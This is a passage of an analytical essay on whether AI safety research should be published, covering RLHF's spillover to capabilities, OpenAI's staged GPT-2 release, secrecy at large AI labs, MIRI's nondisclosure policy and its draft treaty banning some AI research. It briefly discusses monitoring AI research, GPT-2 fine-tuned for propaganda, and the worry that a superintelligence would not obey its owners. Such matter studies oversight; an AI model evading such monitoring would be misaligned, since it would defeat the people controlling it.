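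Christiano expected somebody to develop RLHF eventually, and named a team at OpenAI that he thought would have built something equally good. Habryka answered that the team's leader also cared about safety, so he hardly counted as an independent rediscoverer. He added that no other laboratory focused on capabilities had set up its own RLHF training, apart from Anthropic, which former OpenAI staff had founded. But DeepMind had trained its chatbot Sparrow with RLHF and published the results in September 2022, before ChatGPT came out.

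DeepMind's Sparrow suggests that RLHF would have reached chatbots even without ChatGPT, though DeepMind could build on what OpenAI had published. The method had been public since 2017, but most other researchers showed little interest until a successful product showed what it could do. By one count, papers on RLHF rose from 25 in 2021 to 1,777 in 2025. Withholding the early papers might therefore have made little difference to most of the field. It would not have stopped ChatGPT either, because the researchers worked at OpenAI, which built it. To keep RLHF out of ChatGPT, they would have had to do the work elsewhere or not at all.

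Christiano also doubted that delay would have done much good. He thought that if developers had avoided RLHF, people would have underestimated AI for longer and then rushed to invest when they discovered what it could do. He preferred a world where it already costs $10 billion to train a transformative system to one where it costs $1 billion, because developers in the second could still increase their spending very quickly. He expected most useful safety research to happen when systems were close to being dangerous, so an abrupt change would waste the time that mattered most.

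But he admitted that the benefits had also been smaller than he hoped. He had expected debate and similar methods to start working on fairly small language models, but he underestimated the size needed by a factor of about 100. Most of the follow-up research did not work well on GPT-3, so safety researchers could perhaps have worked on other things while waiting for someone else to develop RLHF. He considered this the best argument that the early work had made little difference.

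### Measuring the spillover

Induction heads and RLHF are well known because they are the most striking examples, so they are weak evidence about the average safety paper. One commenter on 307th's post thought that safety researchers' total contribution to capabilities was negligible, with some interpretability work as the most likely exception. Nobody seems to have measured this directly.

*Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models an AI company that divides its computing power between capabilities research, safety research and customers. In the model, a regulator can fix the shares before anyone knows how well safety research works, and loses little by doing so unless safety research also advances capabilities. If it does, the loss from the rule may be much larger or smaller than the regulator planned. This is a good reason to measure how much safety research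 advances capabilities, but Gan assumes an amount for each scenario instead of estimating it from data.

Researchers could begin to estimate how much safety research contributes to capabilities by counting how often capabilities papers cite safety papers. The count would include H3's citation of Anthropic's work, but it would treat that citation the same whether the borrowed test improved perplexity by 3 points or 0.2. It would also miss everything that companies use without publishing. A better study would rebuild a sample of the citing systems without the borrowed ideas and measure how much worse they performed. H3's published comparisons come unusually close to doing this.

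### How long a withheld idea stays unknown

The people who argued about these examples in 2023 and 2024 assumed that humans would make the rediscoveries. *TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) tested how well AI systems choose experiments. Each system proposed experiments and interpreted the results for eight open-ended problems in AI research, such as selecting training data, while a separate coding agent ran the experiments. Jaffe and Sherburn also recruited 24 human experts, at least two for each problem, and used the best human attempt as the standard. The best system, Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5, was 2.3 times as efficient, reaching the same score with less than half as much computing time. Its runs cost $282 on average, compared with $9,123 for the experts' runs. Among the leading systems, this efficiency had doubled about every three months since December 2025.

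These results suggest that withheld ideas will be rediscovered sooner than they used to be, though this is an inference, because Jaffe and Sherburn did not study rediscovery. Suppose a company would need 12 months of experiments, chosen by a top expert, to find a training method that somebody else is withholding. At 2.3 times the efficiency, it would need about five months. If efficiency also kept doubling every three months during the search, it would need about three and a half. The 95% confidence interval for Opus 5.5 runs from 1.15 to 4.37, which alone would put the five-month estimate anywhere from about three to ten months.

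The inference is strongest for ideas like H3, which combine and adapt known parts. Jaffe and Sherburn sorted 540 of the AI systems' final solutions by originality and found none with a major component new to the literature. They found none among the human experts' solutions either. The problems came with quick, reliable scores and allowed only 40 hours on a single chip, so neither the experts nor the AI systems had much reason to invent something. When the researchers hid the scoring method on four of the problems, the efficiency of the two systems they tested fell by about half. The experiment therefore gives little evidence of how soon an AI system would rediscover a new theory of the kind MIRI was looking for, especially if nobody had thought to pose the problem.

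Faster rediscovery generally favours publishing, especially when companies would keep the rediscovered idea secret. But cheap experiments also give a reason to withhold. In 2024 leogao argued that untested ideas were worth little because laboratories had too many to try. That argument is weaker when a company can test an idea for a few hundred dollars, because the company has less reason to ignore a speculative post by an alignment researcher and can use a good idea much sooner.

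## Secrecy at the large AI companies and its different motives

The companies most able to use an alignment researcher's ideas now keep many of their own private. Since 2019 the largest have withheld models, training methods and, reportedly, whole papers. They have cited misuse, competition and the danger of speeding up AI, sometimes all at once. A company that withholds a training method usually protects its income, while a nonprofit like MIRI gives up credit and outside help by withholding its results, though the two policies can look alike from outside. Outsiders therefore have reason to look at what a company hides and how it uses what it hides, as well as the reasons it gives.

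### GPT-2 and the fear of misuse

On 14 February 2019, OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model with 1.5 billion parameters, in *Better language models and their implications* (2019). OpenAI had trained it to predict the next word in text from eight million web pages. The company published samples of the model's writing, a technical paper and a much smaller version of the model. It withheld the full model, the training code and the dataset because it feared people would use them to produce misleading news, impersonate others online or automate spam and abuse.

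OpenAI did not withhold the full GPT-2 model in order to slow AI down. It described a slowdown as a side effect of controlling this kind of research, which it said nobody could do "without slowing down the progress of AI as a whole". A company that feared acceleration would also have withheld different information. OpenAI disclosed that GPT-2 was a scaled-up version of an earlier model, with more than ten times the parameters and data, and that it expected still more data and computing power to bring further improvement. A well-funded laboratory could learn from this what to build next without having OpenAI's copy of the model.

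In its original announcement, OpenAI promised only to discuss the strategy again in six months. MIT Technology Review describes the release in stages as a revision that OpenAI made in May. The company then released larger and larger versions, and its partners at Cornell University asked people how credible they found the text from each.

| Release in 2019 | Parameters | Share of full size | Credibility out of 10 |
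|---|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | 8% | Not given |
| May | 355 million | 24% | 6.07 |
| August | 774 million | 52% | 6.72 |
| November | 1.5 billion | 100% | 6.91 |

The last step added only 0.19 points, which made OpenAI more willing to take it. The staged release worked as intended here, letting the company measure the effect of one version before deciding whether to release the next.

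OpenAI also gave four research groups access to the larger models before the public had them. One group, at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies, trained versions of GPT-2 to write propaganda for white supremacists, Marxists, jihadists and anarchists. OpenAI's own detector recognised about 95% of the full model's text. If 1% of a million posts were machine-written and the detector were also right about 95% of the human posts, it would correctly flag 9,500 posts and wrongly flag 49,500. OpenAI thought a working system would probably need to be at least 99.9% accurate.

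OpenAI watched websites and forums where people organise disinformation and harassment. Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues (2019), in *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models*, reported some talk of misusing GPT-2 but no sign of anybody writing the code to do it. The people discussing it seemed to know little about machine learning, and their interest had declined by mid-May. Solaiman and colleagues thought press coverage of the announcement had prompted the discussion, which makes it a small example of an attention hazard. They could not rule out misuse by governments or sophisticated criminals, who are much harder to observe.

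The lack of visible misuse doesn't prove that withholding GPT-2 prevented any. By August OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated the model, and the chip company NVIDIA had trained one more than five times as large. Two master's students at Brown University published a copy, partly to show how easy it was. By November models larger than GPT-2 were publicly available, and OpenAI still saw no strong evidence of misuse. So the original fear was probably exaggerated, at least for a model of that quality. In *Our principles*, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman (2026), called it "a misplaced worry", but credited it with leading the company to release its systems gradually so that society could adapt to each one.

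A staged release also works only if the later stages stay private until they are due. *The Gradient of Generative AI Release* (2023) gives the example of Stability AI, which in 2022 let people use its image generator Stable Diffusion through a website before releasing the model itself. Somebody leaked the model 12 days later.

### Complaints about reproducibility and publicity

Hugh Zhang, a researcher at Stanford, asked OpenAI in The Gradient to release the full GPT-2 model. He argued that AI had advanced quickly because researchers could build on one another's code, and that outsiders must be able to check extraordinary results. OpenAI had selected its best samples, and even the most famous one, about English-speaking unicorns, described the animals as having one horn in one sentence and four in the next. OpenAI had also not compared GPT-2 with rival models in ways that would show whether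 it was better.

Zhang distinguished technologies that destroy from technologies that deceive. People who know about Photoshop are harder to fool with a doctored photograph, whereas knowing about nuclear weapons doesn't protect anyone from fallout. He therefore wanted the public to have access to text generators so that people could learn what they can do. He accepted that a short delay might sometimes be sensible if the company committed to a release date. A date would also have let outsiders check whether the company kept its word.

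Others objected to the publicity. The digital-rights group EFF thought OpenAI had handled the release badly and hinted at dangers without backing them up, whether or not it was right to withhold the model. Some people accused the company of seeking hype, an accusation that a former OpenAI intern discussed in KDnuggets' *OpenAI’s GPT-2* (2019). The publicity is compatible with a sincere fear of misuse, because a company that expects a flood of fake text has reason to warn people. It would make little sense if OpenAI had mainly feared acceleration, since competitors also learn from headlines about a model "too dangerous to release" that the technique works.

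OpenAI had defenders too. The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn't Release Their Full Language Model* answered the comparison with Photoshop by pointing out that fake media had never been easier to generate and that people had never relied more on social media for the truth.

### Does publication help attackers or defenders?

Shevlane and Dafoe noticed that both sides in the GPT-2 debate had borrowed their ideas from computer security. In that field, the usual argument for publishing a software flaw is that attackers will find it anyway and defenders need to know about it. This works because a programmer can usually fix a flaw within weeks, and automatic updates then deliver the fix to everyone.

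AI misuse is often harder to repair because it exploits ordinary social habits. Criminals have used artificial speech to impersonate a company's chief executive by phone. They exploited people's habit of recognising one another by voice, which nobody can patch and few would want to give up. Software that detects artificial voices might help, but it would have to monitor many innocent calls, and attackers can train their systems to evade it. Grover's developers, who built the model to write fake news, found that articles that got past their detector were harder to detect afterwards unless they trained the detector on many of them.

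Publication also helps defenders less if they could have made the discovery themselves. When a social network is attacked, the defender may be a company like Facebook, which employs many AI researchers, while most of its attackers do not. Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively concluded that publishing AI research makes misuse worse on balance in "a significant fraction of cases", and more often than in computer security. Their argument rests on a handful of examples, and GPT-2 turned out to be fairly harmless. They also left out the benefits of publication unrelated to security, so they were not recommending that researchers usually withhold their work.

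Their account of who gains from each part of a publication helps in judging motives. A trained model is most valuable to people who can't afford to train one, and code is most valuable to people who can't write it. Strong laboratories can often rebuild both from a good paper, so they gain most from the idea. When OpenAI withheld the model but published the paper, it mainly held back people with little money or skill, as a company worried about spammers might want to. A company that hides its ideas mainly holds back strong competitors. Both a wish to protect profits and a fear of a race to AGI could explain that choice, so outsiders need other evidence to tell which motive matters more.

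### What OpenAI and Anthropic have said about acceleration

In its 2018 charter, OpenAI predicted that "safety and security concerns" would reduce its publishing, but that sharing research on safety, policy and standards would become more important. It warned of a late race to AGI that would leave no time for precautions, and promised to stop competing with a safety-conscious project that got close to AGI first. It did not explain whether it would publish less because of the race, misuse or both. OpenAI also said it had to stay at the cutting edge of AI capabilities, which MIRI did not aim to do.

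OpenAI was more specific five years later, when its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) cited "the competitive landscape and the safety implications" of large models as its reasons for omitting GPT-4's size, design, hardware, training data and training method. The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief scientist, Ilya Sutskever, told a reporter that safety was "not yet as salient a reason as the competitive side", though he expected that to change as models became more dangerous (Vincent, *OpenAI co-founder on company's past approach to openly sharing research*). He also called the company's earlier openness a mistake. His ranking of the two reasons is unusually good evidence of motive, because a company has little to gain by admitting that it cares more about competitors than about safety.

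OpenAI did take acceleration seriously when deciding when and how to launch GPT-4. It defined "acceleration risk" as the danger that a race would lower safety standards, spread bad norms and bring advanced AI sooner, and named this as one reason for spending six months on safety work before the launch. It recruited people with good forecasting records, who predicted that waiting another six months would reduce the risk, as would a quieter launch than GPT-3's. OpenAI had finished training GPT-4 in August 2022 and launched it in March 2023, without the further delay. A company that mainly wanted to avoid acceleration would probably have waited, but OpenAI had other aims. Its concern about acceleration seems to have affected the launch more than the decision to hide the method.

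OpenAI was much more open about safety than about how it had built GPT-4. It explained, for example, how it taught the model which requests to refuse. A second copy of GPT-4 used written criteria to classify each answer as a proper refusal, an evasive refusal, a harmful answer or a safe one. The training then rewarded the model for refusing harmful requests and penalised it for refusing harmless ones. Other developers could copy this method to make their chatbots safer and less annoying to use. OpenAI therefore gave away something of commercial value while keeping secret even the model's parameter count, which would be hard for a criminal to use.

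Critics complained that the secrecy made GPT-4 harder to study. Ben Schmidt of Nomic AI said he could not tell where the model was likely to fail without knowing its training data. He compared it to a self-driving car, which he would not trust in snow if it had never trained in snow. Sutskever agreed that it would be good for more people to study such models, and OpenAI gave some academic institutions access.

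Anthropic came closest to MIRI's reasoning in *Core views on AI safety* (2023), where it wrote that it generally did not publish capabilities research because "we do not wish to advance the rate of AI capabilities progress". It trained the first version of its chatbot, Claude, in spring 2022 and used it for safety research before offering it to the public. By March 2023 it had begun to release Claude, on the grounds that the gap between Claude and other public models had narrowed.

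The delay is better evidence of concern about acceleration than the statement is, because Anthropic probably lost customers by waiting, whereas a company loses very little by hiding a training method. Anthropic also published alignment methods that it called economically valuable, which a company interested only in profit might have kept secret. But it believed it needed the most advanced models for its safety research, and it later released models, including Claude 3 Opus, that it presented as advancing the frontier. Selling those models could spur on competitors even if Anthropic kept its methods private.

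Anthropic's rule was almost the reverse of MIRI's. Anthropic withheld what it classified as capabilities research and published much of its alignment work, including the interpretability research on induction heads that later helped other researchers design H3.

### Publication in 2025 and 2026

In spring 2025 the *Financial Times* reported that Google DeepMind had made it harder for its researchers to publish. The newspaper had spoken to seven current and former DeepMind scientists, according to The Next Web's *DeepMind’s new research restrictions threaten AI innovation, warns Iris.ai CEO* (2025). Slashdot's *DeepMind is Holding Back Release of AI Research* (2025) says that "strategic" papers on generative AI had to wait six months and that researchers often had to persuade several colleagues that a paper was worth publishing. One researcher could not imagine the company now releasing its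 papers on the transformer, the design on which Google's competitors, including OpenAI, had built their language models.

Requiring researchers to make a case for publication resembles MIRI's policy, but the reported details suggest a commercial motive. A method that is dangerous because it brings AGI closer may still be dangerous six months later, when its value as a trade secret may have declined. Sherwood News' *Google’s DeepMind is withholding AI research for competitive advantage* adds that, according to researchers, DeepMind held back work that showed Google's models performing worse than others, which concerns about misuse or acceleration don't explain very well. DeepMind also reportedly held back work on weaknesses in OpenAI's models, but the motive there is less clear because describing a weakness can help attackers. Outsiders could judge better if DeepMind published the number of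 papers it delayed and the category of reason for each, which would reveal almost nothing about the papers' contents.

Safety documents were sometimes late as well. Fortune (2025) reported on 9 April that Google had still not published a model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, a week after describing the card as "forthcoming". A model card summarizes what a model is for, how the developer tested it and where it fails. OpenAI had released its Deep Research model weeks before the matching safety document. Customers already had the products, so these delays seem unlikely to have slowed AI down. Haste is a more likely explanation than any of the motives for secrecy.

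Altman had doubts about OpenAI's secrecy. In early 2025 a Reddit user asked whether the company would release some models and publish some research. According to Vice, Altman answered that OpenAI had been "on the wrong side of history" and needed a different open-source strategy, but that not everyone there agreed and it was not the top priority. In his April 2026 statement of principles, he promised to put general AI in as many hands as possible but did not mention publishing research.

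### The consequences for a small safety group

A small group that wants to avoid speeding up AGI has to consider who would learn something from its paper. When the leading companies published their methods, a useful trick one of them found soon became available to everybody. Now a leading company may already be using a trick that the companies behind it have never heard of, in which case a paper describing that trick would help only the companies that are behind.

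Suppose, for illustration, that a paper describes a shortcut that would save two months for any company that doesn't already have it. There is an 80% chance that the leading company has it, but only a 25% chance that a company a year behind does. Publishing the paper then saves the leader 0.4 months on average and the follower 1.5. If the leader will build AGI first, publication brings AGI forward by less than two weeks and reduces the leader's advantage over the follower by more than a month.

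If the leading AI company already has the shortcut that a research group has found, the group has less reason to withhold its paper for fear of bringing the first AGI sooner. Publishing could still help followers catch up, which matters more if the group worries about how many companies will be able to build AGI, or about a leader that has too little time to be careful. The followers may not have enough chips to use the shortcut, however. Several companies are at the front, each keeping its own secrets, so a trick that one of them uses every day may be new to the others, and an unusual theory may be new to all of them.

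The safety benefits of a paper depend on the same companies. A group that can't see how the best models work has to test its methods on weaker ones, and may never find out whether those methods work on the systems that concern it most. It could share a sensitive result privately with the safety team at a leading company, much as OpenAI shared GPT-2 with selected researchers. If the company already knows the part that advances capabilities, sharing the result adds little danger and may make the company's model safer. But the group can't easily find out whether the company knows it, because an employee who confirmed this would be giving away a trade secret.

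## MIRI's move to public advocacy and proposed legal limits on research

In 2018 MIRI was content to leave most outreach to other people. In 2023 it made policy and communications its priorities, a change it announced in January 2024. It now wanted governments to agree to halt progress towards smarter-than-human AI, and wanted the public to understand why. Malo Bourgon, who had managed MIRI's daily business for years, replaced Soares as chief executive, and Soares became president.

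### Why MIRI turned to advocacy

MIRI no longer expected anyone to solve alignment in time. Its main programme had failed by 2020, and Soares and Yudkowsky had found no alternative that gave them much hope. When MIRI polled most of its researchers in autumn 2023, their median estimate was that AGI would arrive in nine years. Because of OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, some staff also believed that developers might need few or no new algorithms to build an AGI capable of destroying the world. If so, withholding ideas would gain little time, because companies could build one by running their existing methods on more chips.

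Political action also looked less hopeless than before. In March 2023 Yudkowsky called in TIME for a worldwide halt to large training runs. According to Harlan Stewart, who writes MIRI's newsletter, the article was the most viewed page on TIME's website for a week and prompted questions at a White House briefing. That December Bourgon attended a Senate forum on AI risk, where Majority Leader Chuck Schumer began by asking everyone how likely they thought a doomsday scenario was. MIRI still thought its policy work was very unlikely to succeed, but more likely to succeed than any other plan it knew of.

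One staff member dissented in a footnote to the announcement, arguing that research was what MIRI did best and that it should aim technical arguments at government scientists and AI companies. A reader feared that MIRI would gain little political influence and would mainly discourage people from technical work. Safety papers have multiplied since then, so any discouragement can't have been very widespread.

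In June 2024 MIRI (2024) announced that its Agent Foundations team, including Scott Garrabrant, would leave and work independently, because Soares and Yudkowsky doubted that this kind of research would produce significant results in time. At the end of the year MIRI wrote that alignment research, its own and everyone else's, had gone "far too slowly to prevent disaster".

### What became of the nondisclosure policy

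MIRI does not appear to have formally withdrawn its 2018 policy, but it stopped doing most of the research the policy covered. In late 2025 it still supported a small amount of in-house alignment research, but it does not seem to have said whether the policy applies to that work.

In 2023 a member of MIRI's communications staff admitted that the organization had not been good at explaining its research, partly because explaining is hard and partly because "we were/are keeping our work secret on purpose". The wording "were/are" suggests that even this staff member was unsure whether the secrecy policy was still in force. The staff member did not expect secrecy to hinder advocacy, since reporters mostly asked basic questions, such as why people can't just unplug a dangerous AI.

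Duncan Sabien, the MIRI employee who answered donors' questions in late 2025, thought people slightly overestimated how much work MIRI had withheld for fear of speeding up AI. Speaking personally, Sabien called the Agent Foundations team "a slam dunk" because many of its ideas had become basic to how the field discusses agents. The field could adopt these ideas because the team published much of its work. But MIRI's secret programme was too different from the team's work for a fair comparison.

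Soares, Yudkowsky and Bourgon do not seem to have published a view on whether the policy's benefits outweighed its drawbacks. Thomas Kwa's judgement that his team had been too cautious is one of the few detailed assessments by anyone who worked under confidentiality at MIRI. Soares probably still accepted the principle behind the policy in 2023, when he argued that interpretability research would eventually have to be kept private.

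MIRI's newer work is mostly public. Its Technical Governance Team, launched in 2024, has published the research agenda *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction* and sent comments to American senators and to NIST, the government's standards agency. Peter Barnett and Jeremy Gillen, who had both worked on Kwa's confidential project, published a report arguing that catastrophe is the default result of training powerful AI. None of this would help anyone build AGI, and governments need to be able to read proposals addressed to them, so MIRI's openness about policy is little evidence of what it would do with a technical breakthrough.

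### Public plans and private insights

MIRI had already distinguished plans from technical insights in 2022, when OpenAI published its approach to alignment. OpenAI hoped that AI systems that were not fully aligned could help align stronger ones. Yudkowsky and Soares disagreed with the approach but strongly supported OpenAI's decision to publish it. Rob Bensinger, who wrote up their view, challenged Anthropic and DeepMind to publish their plans too, "with sensitive parts fuzzed out".

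He argued that writing a plan forces a company to state its crucial assumptions in one place, where people can notice conflicts between them. The company could still be vague about steps that would reveal how to make AI more capable. It would need to disclose little, since an outsider doesn't have to know how to train AI systems to criticise the assumption that weak ones will help align strong ones.

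In the discussion that followed, Bensinger went further, saying that people working on AI risk should think aloud more so that information isn't "bottled up in a few brains". One critic replied that they would be much more excited to see more theory from MIRI than more dialogues. MIRI's 2018 announcement was a reasonable public plan by Bensinger's standard, because it gave the secret programme's aims but not its methods.

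### Which research the law would restrict

Yudkowsky and Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* in September 2025. On the book's website, *Why a research ban?* argues for making it illegal to publish clever new AI algorithms. In November, MIRI's governance team published a full draft treaty, *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis, Barnett and a fourth author, 2025). Superintelligence here means AI substantially smarter than humans at all cognitive tasks.

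The draft mainly controls chips. It would prohibit any training run that uses more than 10^24 arithmetic operations, a limit many 2025 models exceeded, and would require approval and monitoring for runs above 10^22. Anyone who owns more than 16 NVIDIA H100 chips, or their equivalent, would have to keep them in monitored facilities. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025.

Better algorithms would undermine these limits. Sixteen H100s running at full capacity would need about two years to perform 10^24 operations. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that algorithmic progress cuts the computation needed for a given level of capability by two-thirds each year. After a little over four years, an equally capable model would need a hundredth of the computation, and those 16 chips could train it in about a week without breaking the limit. Progress can also come in jumps. By the same estimate,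 the transformer alone cut the computation needed by a factor of 7.2, equal to nearly two years of progress at that rate.

In *Pausing AI Developments Isn't Enough* (2023), Yudkowsky proposed lowering the ceiling on computing power as algorithms improved. If algorithms improved threefold each year, the ceiling would have to fall by a factor of about 59,000 in ten years, and governments would end up policing home computers. The alternative is to restrict research on algorithms. New ideas matter less while companies can keep buying chips, but if a treaty stopped them, better algorithms would be the main way left to make progress. This is also how MIRI could think that developers might not need new ideas to reach AGI and still want to ban the search for them.

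The draft would restrict research on much better or cheaper ways to train general-purpose AI, on training spread across many small sites, and on the design and manufacture of better AI chips. Officials would classify each restricted topic as either controlled, in which case they would monitor the research, or prohibited. Countries would have to ban funding, teaching or publishing prohibited research. Work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis or drug discovery would stay legal as long as it did not advance general abilities.

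Safety research would sometimes be hard to classify. The H3 language model would probably count as restricted research, and MIRI's own secret programme might too, because both aimed at better ways to build general-purpose AI. Anthropic's research on induction heads only described existing models, but it contributed to H3. An official reviewing that research in advance would have found its uses as hard to predict as Soares found the uses of MIRI's ideas in 2018.

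### Who would decide, and how they would enforce it

MIRI changed its position on who should be in charge. *A Draft of a Treaty, with Annotations*, which appeared on the website when the book came out, proposes a council of 15 countries that decides most questions by majority vote. The council would include the five permanent members of the UN Security Council and ten others serving two-year terms. In an emergency, the head of the new agency, acting alone, could change the limits on research for up to thirty days.

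In the November draft, the council initially consists of the United States and China, and either can block a decision. Scher and colleagues wanted few decision-makers so that the rules could change quickly. A division of a new technical body, with a representative from each member country, would define and update the restricted topics.

| | MIRI's 2018 policy | November 2025 draft |
|---|---|---|
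| Who must comply | MIRI's staff | Everyone in the member countries |
| What it restricts | Release of results | Research itself, as well as publication |
| Who decides | MIRI | An international body under American and Chinese control at first |
| Enforcement | Confidentiality within MIRI | Legal penalties, interviews, auditors and inspections |

Each country would set up an agency to stay in contact with researchers working near the restricted topics and punish violations. American and Chinese officials could interview researchers, track where they worked and place auditors inside high-risk organisations. Whistleblowers would get legal protection and, if necessary, asylum. MIRI's *Summary* (2026) lists sanctions and, as a last resort, targeted cyber or military attacks against a country or group that tried to build superintelligence anyway.

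The draft also includes a confidential channel where researchers could report restricted discoveries they make by accident. Officials could then notice when several groups had found the same thing, which would help against the unilateralist's curse.

The draft includes a version of MIRI's old rule. The technical body could test new AI models, but it would keep the details of the results secret by default. Its head would release them only if doing so was necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction.

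### Why voluntary silence was not enough

As 307th pointed out, voluntary silence binds only people who are already worried. Suppose 20 groups are equally likely to be the first to find a better training method, and two of them would keep it secret. Their silence matters only in the 10% of cases where one of those two gets there first, and then only until one of the other 18 finds it. A law could bind all 20. Scher and colleagues estimate that even if the whole United States stopped developing AI, a Chinese company might catch up in only about six months. One nonprofit's silence should delay progress by much less, unless the nonprofit has an idea that nobody else is close to finding.

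A ban on publication alone would also fail to restrain the leading companies, which already keep many of their methods secret. They could continue improving their models while the law stopped weaker rivals from learning how. The draft avoids this by banning the research as well. It is much harsher than MIRI's 2018 policy because researchers could no longer explore prohibited topics even in private.

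### Objections and MIRI's replies

Scher and colleagues concede that restricting research is "controversial and normally a bad idea". They hope to keep the restrictions narrow but admit they may have to be fairly broad within AI. Neil Chilson, a former chief technologist of the US Federal Trade Commission, called Yudkowsky and Soares's book "an extreme proposal to effectively outlaw promising AI progress" in Reason's *Superintelligent AI Is Not Coming To Kill You*. He thought they had supported an extraordinary claim with thought experiments and unexamined premises. MIRI answers that even a 10% chance of extinction would justify the restrictions. Someone who puts the chance at one in a million has no reason to accept this, so the dispute is mostly about how dangerous AI is.

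Laws have restricted dangerous knowledge before. The US Atomic Energy Act of 1946 made information about nuclear weapons secret from the moment anyone produced it, even a private citizen. But American courts have never settled whether this violates freedom of speech. The Supreme Court might have decided the question in 1979, when the government tried to stop a magazine from printing an article about the hydrogen bomb, but the government dropped the case. AI research would be a harder case for such a law, because far more people already know how to do it.

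Whether governments could enforce the ban depends on how many people they have to watch. *Why a research ban?* guesses that a law against publishing new algorithms would deter 99.9% of people, leaving the rest to the police and intelligence agencies. Scher and colleagues estimate that the top AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff and that about 70,000 people attend the leading conferences. If 0.1% ignored the law, that would be about five of the staff or 70 of the attendees. The same share of ten million people with basic technical knowledge of AI would be 10,000, though very few of those could make an important discovery. Scher and colleagues admit that a few researchers with ordinary computers might escape notice while developing a new kind of AI. They would still have to work without conferences, open funding or most of their potential colleagues.

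The plan relies partly on interviewing human researchers, which has become a weakness as AI systems have improved. When the team wrote the plan, existing systems did not seem able to contribute much to AI research, but by October 2026 the best ones chose experiments more efficiently than human experts. Interviews can't reveal what an AI system has discovered inside a data centre if nobody there has told the researchers. Scher and colleagues had warned that once AI could do much of this work, which may already be the case, governments would have to control how people use existing models as well as how they train new ones, and that this would be more invasive.

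The draft would also give two governments great power over science in other countries and new ways to track researchers. Scher and colleagues reply that the present course is more likely to lead to authoritarian rule, because one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. They suggest limiting the risk of abuse through narrow legal powers, transparency and control by several countries. Their reply assumes that someone can build a superintelligence that obeys its owners, which MIRI considers unlikely. If MIRI is right, its better reply is that an overbearing agency would be less bad than extinction. But if superintelligence is far off, the agency would create a risk of abuse long before it prevented anything.

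### Bills and statements in 2026

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2026) published their agreement in a conference's proceedings in July, still acknowledging that the political will for it did not exist. Interest had grown by September. *The Growing Push to Ban Superintelligent AI* (Perrigo, 2026) reported on bills in Britain and the United States. That month, several world leaders at the United Nations called for restraint in the race to superintelligence. *Statement* (Aguirre, 2026), a response from the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, welcomed their call but asked for practical solutions.

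Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar announced the American bill on 3 September. Axios' *Bernie Sanders floats ban on superintelligent AI* (2026) described Sanders as the first prominent American politician to call for an outright ban. According to Sanders and Casar's *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, the bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a new agency had set safety rules. Offenders could face up to 20 years in prison. The bill's definition of superintelligence includes systems that only match people across a broad range of tasks, which is closer to the usual meaning of AGI. Gizmodo's *Bernie Sanders Calls for Global Ban on AI ‘Superintelligence’* considered the bill unlikely to pass under the current administration.

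Soares advised Representative Brad Sherman on a much milder bill. It would fund research into how to detect and prevent AI systems developing their own goals, and would restrict nobody (Office of Rep. Sherman, *The AI Research and Threat Assessment Act*). The published summary of the Sanders–Casar bill has no specific rule about publishing research either. A paper on a faster training method would apparently remain legal under that bill unless the new agency decided that writing it counted as advanced AI development.
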